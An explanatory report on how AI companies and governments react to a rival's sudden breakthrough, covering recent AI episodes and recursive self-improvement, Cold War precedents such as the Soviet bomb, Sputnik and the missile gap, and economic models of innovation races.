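# How AI companies and governments react to a rival's sudden breakthrough, from ChatGPT to DeepSeek-R1 and after

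## What counts as a rival breakthrough, and what it can change

A rival breakthrough is news that a competitor has done something others did not expect of it so soon. In artificial intelligence (AI), the competitor may be a company or a country, and the surprise may be what its system can do, how many people use it, or how little it cost to build. The technique need not be new. Governments and companies base their plans on estimates of how advanced their rivals are, and a rival breakthrough gives them reason to revise those estimates. They may then spend more, release systems sooner or drop precautions, or they may keep to their existing plans.

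The best-known rival breakthrough predates modern AI. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and the shock of finding oneself behind is now often called a "Sputnik moment". In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts describes how a country might also lose its lead slowly. Chinese companies could build AI into factories and cities year after year, until American policymakers realised that they had backed the wrong approach. Such a change could matter more than any single launch, but it is not a rival breakthrough, because there is no particular day on which anyone has to react. A false report that a rival has crossed a threshold can have the same effect as a true one, because people react to what they believe and may learn the truth only afterwards.

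### Frontier laboratories and their models

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, spent on data, specialised staff and "compute" (the chips and infrastructure that do the calculating). That cost keeps the group small, and is also why news that a rival paid far less can be as unsettling as news that a rival has a better model.

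A model of this kind is a very large network of simple processing nodes, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called "weights". During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so nobody writes the resulting skills by hand. The developer then trains the model further on narrower material, for instance to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or refuse dangerous requests. This stage is called post-training. The same experts found that since the beginning of 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training, and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer, than from size alone. This probably makes surprises more likely, because outsiders can't see a better training method being developed the way they can see a data centre being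 built.

After training a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, and decides whether to offer it to its own staff, selected customers or the public. A finished model can go unreleased for months. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November after Anthropic let it examine internal data. METR found, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three recent models that Anthropic had trained but not released, the first of them complete since July. Competitors may therefore learn of an ability well after a rival has developed it.

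Most of the leading American laboratories keep their best models' weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and change or withdraw a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that open-weight models appeal to companies and governments because they can adapt them and run them on their own systems. But the developer cannot recall an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and copies are hard to trace once they spread. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows with the model's size, so developers need to think about it before training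 begins. Rushing a release is riskier with an open-weight model, because a company that skipped a test on a closed model can fix the fault later, while the maker of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a sequence in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

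The "self" in recursive self-improvement can be a program that edits its own files or a whole laboratory in which AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together produce each new model, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The process is recursive when the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a larger share of the work does not prove that this is happening. A company could hand all its programming to AI and still take as long to develop each new model as it took for the last, if something other than programming caused the delay.

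Researchers also differ on how much an AI must do alone to count as improving itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By the looser definition, the process has plausibly begun at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders have limited ability to check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

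Nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement exists in the stricter sense. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it was "not there yet". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though development could speed up further. A headline that a rival is "close to self-improving AI" might be using either definition, and a government that mistakes the weaker claim for the stronger one is reacting to a false alarm.

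### What people mean by racing

Racing means speeding up because of a rival. The definition includes the cause because a laboratory can also speed up for its own reasons. METR was confident, for example, that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power it used for training. Better AI tools caused most of it, and a company would want those even without competitors. Timing can also be misleading, since a company that announces a data centre a month after a rival's launch may have been negotiating for the land and electricity since the year before.

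Commentators group together three ways a company can react to a rival's breakthrough. First, it can add money, chips and people. This is comparatively easy to see because listed companies publish their capital spending, but it works slowly because buildings and power supplies take time. Second, it can release a model earlier, either by bringing the launch forward or by opening to the public a model it would otherwise have limited to testers. Outsiders see the launch date but seldom the date it replaced. Third, it can do fewer safety checks. It might shorten the testing, lower the standard a model must meet, or launch without a planned safeguard.

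Cuts to safety checks are the hardest to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. These practices remain largely voluntary, although a few legal regimes have begun to require some of them. In many places a company could therefore relax its checks without breaking any law, and perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

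Spending, release decisions and safeguards can change independently. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They still released the models, with additional safeguards, while companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure. The same period could look like a race or like growing caution, depending on whether one followed only the spending or only the safeguards. The three can also change together, because a fast pace of development creates pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. But a rise in spending is weak evidence that safety work has suffered, and some of the money might even fund more of it.

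### Holding back when a rival is close

Restraint means choosing to develop or release AI more slowly than one could, alone or by agreement. If several companies or states were holding back and then learned that a rival was close to self-improving AI, would they continue to hold back?

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. It says a coordinated pause is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret while the others paused could take the lead.

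Self-improvement would raise the value of that lead. If two laboratories are half a year apart and progress at the same speed, the follower stays half a year behind. But if AI doubles the leader's pace and not the follower's, after twelve months the follower is a year and a half behind, measured at the old rate of progress. A follower who expects this has a strong reason to stop holding back immediately. This reasoning assumes that the follower's own tools do not improve, but in practice it may be able to buy or build similar ones. The leader may also run into delays that AI does not remove. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

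The news could also encourage restraint. A company that concluded it could no longer catch up would gain little by hurrying, and governments that had thought self-improvement remote might become more willing to agree on limits. Whether the news leads to haste or restraint presumably depends on how far ahead the rival seems and whether anyone can confirm the news.

Most of the available evidence comes from earlier shocks. Some surprised nearly everyone with an interest in AI. Kimi K3, for example, took the American technology industry by surprise, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Other shocks surprised a few competitors or investors but left specialists fairly calm.

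| Date | Episode | Who was surprised, and by what |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet atomic test | American officials, most of whom had expected a Soviet bomb some years later |
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik 1 | The American public and its politicians, by a Soviet satellite in orbit before any American one |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Google and other technology companies, by how quickly the public took to a kind of system that they already knew how to build |
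| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Investors and American AI companies, by a strong Chinese model with a reported training cost far below the usual |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 | OpenAI, by how far Google had caught up |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | People outside Anthropic, by a model that could find serious software vulnerabilities in the thousands |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The American technology industry, by a Chinese model near the level of the best American ones at a lower price |
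| September to November 2026 | News of approaching self-improvement | Governments, competitors and the public, by signs that AI was speeding up AI research inside the leading laboratories |

These episodes are only indirect evidence of whether restraint would survive a rival's breakthrough, because hardly anyone was bound by an agreement to hold back at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on international control of atomic energy before 1949, and no treaty kept either of them from launching a satellite in 1957. The AI companies of 2022 and 2025 had at most their own policies, which they could rewrite. Those that sped up broke no promise to a rival. Many were already moving about as fast as they could, so their reactions can't show whether they would have kept holding back if they had been doing so.

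Judging from the record may therefore lead us to overestimate the danger to a real agreement. A party to one would know that its own defection might free all the others from their commitments, and it could use inspections to check whether the alarming news was true. But we may also underestimate the danger, because few people in 2022 thought that a lead in chatbots would be permanent, whereas a lead in self-improving AI might be. The earlier episodes don't show which error is larger.

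Autumn 2026 is the closest example of this case. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump among those who disagreed. Less than two months later, METR found that Anthropic itself had roughly doubled its pace. By then several laboratories had publicly endorsed restraint, though this committed them to very little.

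## The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and Sputnik in 1957

### How the United States found out about the Soviet bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected traces of radioactive dust on its filters. This was the 112th alert from a detection network the Air Force had been building since 1947, and earthquakes and other natural events had set off the first 111. More flights collected more dust, and American scientists concluded, with British help, that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. President Harry Truman told the public on 23 September.

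American intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents on nuclear history, found that CIA analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 just possible. They repeated the 1953 forecast three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only a few months, which was roughly true of the earliest date, but the test came almost four years before the date analysts had thought most probable. Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up, and didn't know that other countries could detect it.

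### The case against building the hydrogen bomb

The atomic bombs of the 1940s worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb or the "Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Its builders could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium. American scientists had discussed the idea for years, but nobody knew how to make it work.

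The Soviet test made the proposed hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, an urgent question. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to commit as much talent and money to the Super as the first atomic bombs had taken. At his request the commission consulted its nine scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, and none supported a high-priority programme (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

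Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop the weapon. They pointed out that its power had no upper limit, so using it would kill vast numbers of civilians, and they feared what fallout from even a few such bombs might do to the whole world. They recognized that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that American work on the bomb would not deter it. If the Soviets ever used one, they reasoned, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs, so American security did not depend on matching the Soviet weapon.

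In the same report, the advisers asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not recommending restraint in general. They also thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to make its promise conditional and to invite other countries to pledge not to build such weapons. They argued that even without inspectors, the pledge would be hard to break secretly, because a country would have to test the bomb before it could rely on it. Other countries could probably detect the test from a distance, and the network that had detected the Soviet test in September would be used to monitor compliance.

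The commissioners split three to two against going ahead. In November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, now printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, setting out their views. All five agreed that the Soviets could probably develop a Super in about the same time as the Americans, that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 Supers might add little to the area American bombs could already destroy. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, thought that renouncing the weapon would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. But he and the other dissenter, Strauss, both recommended secretly approaching Moscow about arms control before the work began. Henry Smyth, who was in the majority, noted that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

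### "Can the Russians do it?"

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950, 130 days after he had announced the Soviet test, they met with him and recommended that he proceed. According to an account in The New York Review of Books (1982) by McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The exchange was reported second-hand by an assistant to Acheson, who probably heard about it from Acheson almost immediately.

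By then Truman had made up his mind. He had been persuaded by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who told him that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable" and that holding back would not stop the Soviets. The General Advisory Committee disagreed on both points, and Truman's question did not settle either one. The committee disputed the first claim because it thought the atomic stockpile was protection enough. On the second, its majority hoped that American restraint would set an example, though it conceded that the Soviets might build the bomb anyway.

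The question was only whether the Soviets could build a thermonuclear weapon. American officials could not observe Soviet thermonuclear work, and Acheson's advisers agreed that they had to assume it was under way. After intelligence estimates had been off by up to four years, a reassuring one would presumably have had little influence. If a rival's ability to build something is reason enough to build it, almost no news about the rival can justify holding back.

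Other factors also worked against restraint. Acheson asked Oppenheimer and his fellow adviser James Conant why the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint, and Bundy found that neither gave a solid reason. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied hard, and Senator Brien McMahon sent the president a 5,000-word brief, while the scientists who opposed it kept to the rules of secrecy. Truman wanted to decide before the newspapers could start a debate. After the recent Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China, few people in Washington were willing to trust Stalin.

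Truman's first order was narrower than the headlines suggested. In the letter described in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he told Lilienthal to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, at a scale and pace to be agreed with the Department of Defense. The public announcement described this as continuing existing work. On 31 January he also directed the secretaries of state and defense to re-examine national policy in light of the Soviet bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop the weapon. The policy review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (April 1950), which called for a huge increase in military spending.

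As assumed, the Soviets had gone ahead rapidly and with no sign of hesitation, so American restraint would probably not have stopped them. It is less clear whether the United States had to start at once. It tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, and the Soviets followed in August 1953. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955, which leaves out the weaker design of 1953. Strauss believed that the United States could never have caught up if it had waited for the Soviet test. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes and concluded that the Americans could have waited until then and still developed an equivalent weapon in time. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought that an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have done very heavy political damage to a president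 who had decided alone to abstain.

His main regret was that nobody offered Truman a third choice, which was to propose that neither country test a thermonuclear device. Both sides could have continued research on paper, watched for each other's explosions, and resumed if the other cheated. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something close to this, but nobody asked them to develop it. Neither government ever raised the matter with the other, though Stalin might well have refused.

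### What Eisenhower knew before Sputnik

The launch of Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957 alarmed the American public far more than it alarmed President Dwight Eisenhower. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) describes the forecasts the government received after those announcements. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could put a simple satellite in orbit by 1958, and by March 1957 they thought it possible within the year. Spy-plane photographs and new activity at a missile range gave further hints that spring. A few hours before the launch, a senior CIA scientist said that an announcement at any time wouldn't surprise him.

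According to Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley a member of the agency's history staff, so they had a reason to defend its record. The dated memoranda they quote support their main point. But they also concede that the forecasts relied more on educated guesses than hard facts, and that no one could say when Sputnik would launch. A report of 30 September even gave the impression that the launch was not imminent.

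Eisenhower had lost the race to orbit partly by choice. In 1955 his administration picked the Navy's Vanguard rocket over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard would carry better instruments and keep the satellite separate from the secret missile programme. Eisenhower gave little weight to officials' repeated warnings that the first country in orbit would gain great prestige, and after Sputnik's launch he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

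Most people did not believe Eisenhower, and they lacked the information that made him calm. U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, and their photographs had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. In November the CIA director, Allen Dulles, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. Only a few members of Congress had been briefed, and Ryan and Keeley think it understandable that the others saw Sputnik as an intelligence failure. The pressure to respond came from people who were surprised by the launch, while the administration hardly was.

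### The response in money and institutions

The first American attempt at a quick reply to Sputnik failed on 6 December 1957, when a Vanguard rocket rose about a metre from its pad and exploded on national television. Its engineers had planned the launch as a test flight. Meanwhile the government had let the Army try after all, and the Army put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. Vanguard 1 followed on 17 March. If Vanguard 1 would have launched on that date anyway, letting the Army try brought the first American satellite forward by about six weeks.

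The lasting changes were in Washington. In February 1958 the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), with an initial appropriation of $520 million, to manage space and missile research across the services. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress also raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, from about $40 million in fiscal year 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

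Sputnik does not account for all of this. The missile programmes predated it, and NASA began by absorbing an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and a budget of some $100 million. Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying to pass a bill for years, and Sputnik won them enough votes. The tripling of the science budget is harder to explain without the satellite.

### The missile gap

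On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union claimed a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Sputnik then made the claim easy to believe, because a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Many Americans came to fear that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, which became known as the "missile gap". John F. Kennedy, then a senator, used the phrase in August 1958 and campaigned on the issue.

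American analysts could not count Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could produce. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Such estimates were upper limits on what a determined country could do, but readers easily mistook them for forecasts. The same agencies had made a similar estimate about the satellite, which happened to come true. A 1958 CIA review, quoted by Ryan and Keeley, pointed out that the analysts had said only that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, not that they would.

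The method improved slowly. According to the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), two estimates in late 1959 were the first to give more weight to the number of launchers than to the total number of missiles, because launchers mattered more militarily. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, records that the agencies still disagreed widely. Air Force intelligence was consistently the most pessimistic. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, argues that the armed services were glad to use the scare to get more money.

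| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, forecast made in November 1959 | 185 |
| Air Force, forecast made in 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, forecast made in 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, forecast made in 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number later found | 4 |

The last figure comes from Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, and includes prototypes. If it is right, the CIA's forecast was nearly forty times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was twelve times too high. The United States was ahead, so the missile gap was a false alarm, though it grew out of a real event.

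The United States took four years to find out that it had overestimated Soviet missile strength, because U-2 flights had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Each time they found no missiles, Air Force officers could reply that the missiles must be somewhere else. Soviet leaders encouraged the error. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961 observed that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated" an image of great missile strength. By then photographs from American satellites covered much more ground. *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 CIA paper, maintained that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it. That seems fair, because public alarm went well beyond the official numbers. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963.

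The correction did little to slow the American programme. Kennedy sped up missile production within months of becoming president in January 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs during the decade.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 October 1958, less than thirteen months after Sputnik, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stopped after a few more tests in the first days of November. All three kept to this for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

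The Soviet government moved first, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, this put the Americans under strong political pressure. Until then, according to Time magazine, Eisenhower had been willing to negotiate a test ban only together with other disarmament measures, such as a halt in producing nuclear material for weapons. He now proposed a smaller step, and scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August to work out whether a ban could be monitored. On 22 August he announced that the United States would suspend testing and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate.

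Both countries gave up less in the 1958 testing halt than it seems. Sputnik had made people afraid of rockets, but the halt did not cover them, and both countries kept building missiles. Each had also already tested hydrogen bombs, so the halt meant doing without improvements, whereas a ban in 1949 would have meant giving up a weapon that the other side might secretly obtain. The Americans also finished a large series of tests, Hardtack, before they stopped.

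Eisenhower's scientific advisers also thought that the United States would gain from stopping nuclear tests. In the spring of 1958 they concluded that American warheads were technically superior, and that only a lasting halt after the Hardtack tests would preserve this lead for at least several years. They could therefore tell Eisenhower that he would be keeping an advantage, whereas the General Advisory Committee had asked Truman in 1949 to give up a possible one. Sputnik had helped these advisers to be heard, since Eisenhower had upgraded their committee in response to it.

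Detection also mattered, because both governments could expect to notice a large atmospheric explosion and so did not have to rely entirely on each other's word. Small underground tests were harder to detect, and the negotiators in Geneva argued about them for years. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first, and the country did not test again while he was president.

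These conditions were all present in 1958, so it is difficult to say which was decisive. The most important was probably that stopping meant giving up little. Eisenhower also knew privately that the Soviets were not far ahead, which must have made it easier to negotiate while much of the country believed they were.

The moratorium ended without any new breakthrough. On 31 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. A test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have begun preparing while still observing the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. Its detection network could register an explosion within days but gave no warning of the preparations.

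## What the economics of innovation races predicts

During the nuclear arms race, economists began to study how much a company should spend on research when a competitor is working on the same thing. They used simple models of profit-maximising companies to work out how each would respond to the others. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, economists had spent sixty years studying whether a rival's progress makes a company speed up or give up.

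### What a successful company has to lose

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company with a profitable product has less reason to invent a better one than a newcomer has. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and an invention would replace its product and bring in 150. The monopolist would gain only 50, while a newcomer would gain the full 150. Economists call this the replacement effect. For instance, a search company that earns its money from advertising gains less than a start-up does from a chatbot that answers the same questions.

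News of a rival can reverse this. If a newcomer is about to make the invention, the monopolist can't keep its 100 by doing nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the monopolist may then have more at stake than the newcomer, since a monopoly usually earns more than two competitors combined. If the newcomer's success would leave each company with 50, inventing first would be worth 50 to the newcomer and 100 to the monopolist.

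Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that this depends on how certain the threat is. If the timing of the invention is uncertain and the winner takes most of the market, the monopolist tries less hard than its challenger because it keeps earning its old profits until the invention arrives. An established company may therefore respond slowly to a vague threat but quickly to an imminent one.

### Races for a single prize

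Glenn Loury in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980, modelled research as a race for a patent. Each firm's chance of succeeding at any moment depends on how much it spends. The first to succeed gets the patent, and the others get nothing. The two models differ in when firms pay, and this is enough to reverse their predictions about how a firm's spending responds to competition.

In Loury's model, each firm pays the full cost upfront. More rivals reduce each firm's chance of winning, so each spends less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are trying. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. A faster rival also shortens the time a firm expects to pay, so each firm spends more. AI development has both kinds of cost, since a company commits to a data centre years ahead but can stop paying for a training run at any time.

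Neither model can show how a firm reacts to a rival's advance. In both, past research doesn't improve a firm's chance of winning, so no firm is ever ahead or behind, and there is no news to react to until the race is over.

### When a follower gives up

Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole introduced leaders and followers to models of innovation races in 1983 by letting firms build up experience. In their starkest case, even a tiny lead decides the race. The leader can match any extra effort by the follower, so the follower expects to lose and doesn't invest, and the leader can then slow down. Competition survives only if the follower has some chance to leapfrog the leader, or overtake it before it can respond. This can happen if the follower can hide its progress for a while or if a lucky discovery can make up for lost time.

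*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses a version of this model simple enough to work through by hand. Two players race to 16 points for a prize of 20. In each round, each player secretly chooses to advance by two points at a cost of 0.8, by one point at a cost of 0.2, or not at all. If both choose to advance, each also gets a free point, which represents what competitors learn from each other.

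If the players start level, both should choose the expensive option every round. They finish together after six rounds and share the prize, which leaves each with 5.2. If one player starts two points ahead, the other should quit at once, because it cannot draw level in a single round and the leader would see it catching up. The leader then chooses the cheaper option every round, finishes in 14 rounds and keeps 17.2. A lead of just two points therefore more than doubles the length of the race. If the lead is only one point, the follower might draw level in one round, so both players have to randomise.

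Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found a gentler pattern when luck plays a part throughout the race. In their main model, as in a tug of war, only the gap between the competitors matters. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes, because one more success changes each side's chances a great deal when they are nearly level. A follower who is far behind would need a long run of luck. A small setback leads the follower to reduce its effort, whereas in the starkest case of 1983 it leads the follower to abandon the race.

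### The step-by-step model

These races end when someone wins, but AI companies compete for customers year after year. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a model closer to this situation to explain how competition affects research. In its model, two firms sell the same product, and each innovation lowers a firm's production costs by one step. The firms are either level or one step apart.

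A leader earns a profit of p, and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms earn (1 − D)p each, where D measures how fiercely they compete. At D = 0.5 they collude perfectly and split the leader's profit, and at D = 1 they undercut each other until neither earns anything. A firm pays n²/2 for research to move ahead at an average rate of n steps per unit of time, so doubling its speed quadruples the cost. A laggard also catches up by copying, at an additional rate of h and at no cost.

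A leader in this model does no research, because its profit depends only on the size of its lead, and research can't widen that lead. If the leader moved another step ahead, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and remain one step behind.

The other firms set their effort according to the value of the next step. If a step is worth a, a firm chooses the effort n that maximizes na − n²/2, which is n = a. A level firm's effort, n₀, therefore equals the value of moving ahead, and a laggard's effort, n₁, equals the value of catching up.

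Over time each firm passes through all three positions again and again. If firms do not discount the future, their average income can't depend on where they start, so the three positions must be equally good after adding the expected gains and losses from changing position:

- Leader: p − (n₁ + h)n₀
- Level firm: (1 − D)p + n₀² − n₀n₁ − n₀²/2
- Laggard: (n₁ + h)n₁ − n₁²/2

The leader, for example, earns p but loses n₀ in value whenever the laggard catches up, which happens at a rate of n₁ + h. Setting the first two lines equal gives n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Dp, and therefore

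n₀ = √(h² + 2Dp) − h

Setting the last two equal and solving for the laggard's effort gives

n₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2p) − h − n₀

Fiercer competition raises n₀ because a level firm has little profit to lose and much to gain by getting ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. Fiercer competition also lowers n₁ because a laggard that catches up would earn little profit. Aghion and his co-authors call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

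With p = 1 and h = 0.1, each level firm's effort is 0.90 and a laggard's is 0.68 if level firms collude (D = 0.5). If they compete fiercely (D = 1), the figures are 1.32 and 0.52. When the laggard catches up under fierce competition, total effort rises from 0.52 to 2.64, about five times as much. Even under collusion, it rises from 0.68 to 1.81. The former leader accounts for more than half of the increase in both cases, because it did no research while it was ahead.

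### How the inverted U arises

As competition increases, overall innovation first rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U. The effect depends on how much time an industry spends with its firms level and how much with one ahead. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to get ahead, so most industries stay level for a long time. More competition makes these firms work harder, and innovation rises. When competition is already fierce, firms rarely stay level for long, and the industry spends most of its time with a discouraged laggard yet to catch up. More competition then discourages the laggard further, and innovation falls.

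The inverted U appears only for some parameter values. With h = 0.1, more competition always reduces overall innovation. With p = 1, the inverted U requires a copying rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.66.

| Copying rate h | Competition D | Effort of each level firm | Laggard's effort | Share of time level | Overall innovation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 30% | 1.087 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 19% | 1.001 |
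| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 33% | 1.155 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.146 |

The last column varies little, even though level firms' effort changes by almost half or more. A rival that catches up can therefore cause a burst of research even in an industry where competition hardly affects the long-run rate of progress.

Aghion and colleagues found an inverted U between competition and innovation in data on 311 British listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, with patenting highest near the middle of the range of competition. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. The shape remained when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and rulings against monopolies to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. It was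 steeper in industries whose firms had similar levels of technology, as the model implies. When they used research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant, since far fewer firms reported their research spending. Because these findings concern industries over many years, they are weak evidence about what a company does in the weeks after a rival's announcement.

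### Laboratory tests

Economists have also tested these models by paying people, mostly students, to act as firms. The experimenter can then decide who starts ahead and see exactly how much each person invests.

Kassab and Xie ran 470 races with 94 people in Montreal, using the race to 16 points. Players who were level invested most, leaders less and followers least, as the theory implies, but the differences were much smaller than it predicts. In the longer races, level players chose an average of 1.65 on the scale from 0 to 2, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. Many followers continued when, in theory, they should have quit, and leaders rarely relaxed, although about 95% of those who started ahead went on to win. On these averages, a pair's total investment was about 40% higher when the players were level than when one led, far less than the fivefold increase in the worked example.

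In an earlier experiment, however, named *Racing with uncertainty* after Harris and Vickers' paper, Zizzo (2001) concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind. Investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted, and followers did not give up as the gap widened.

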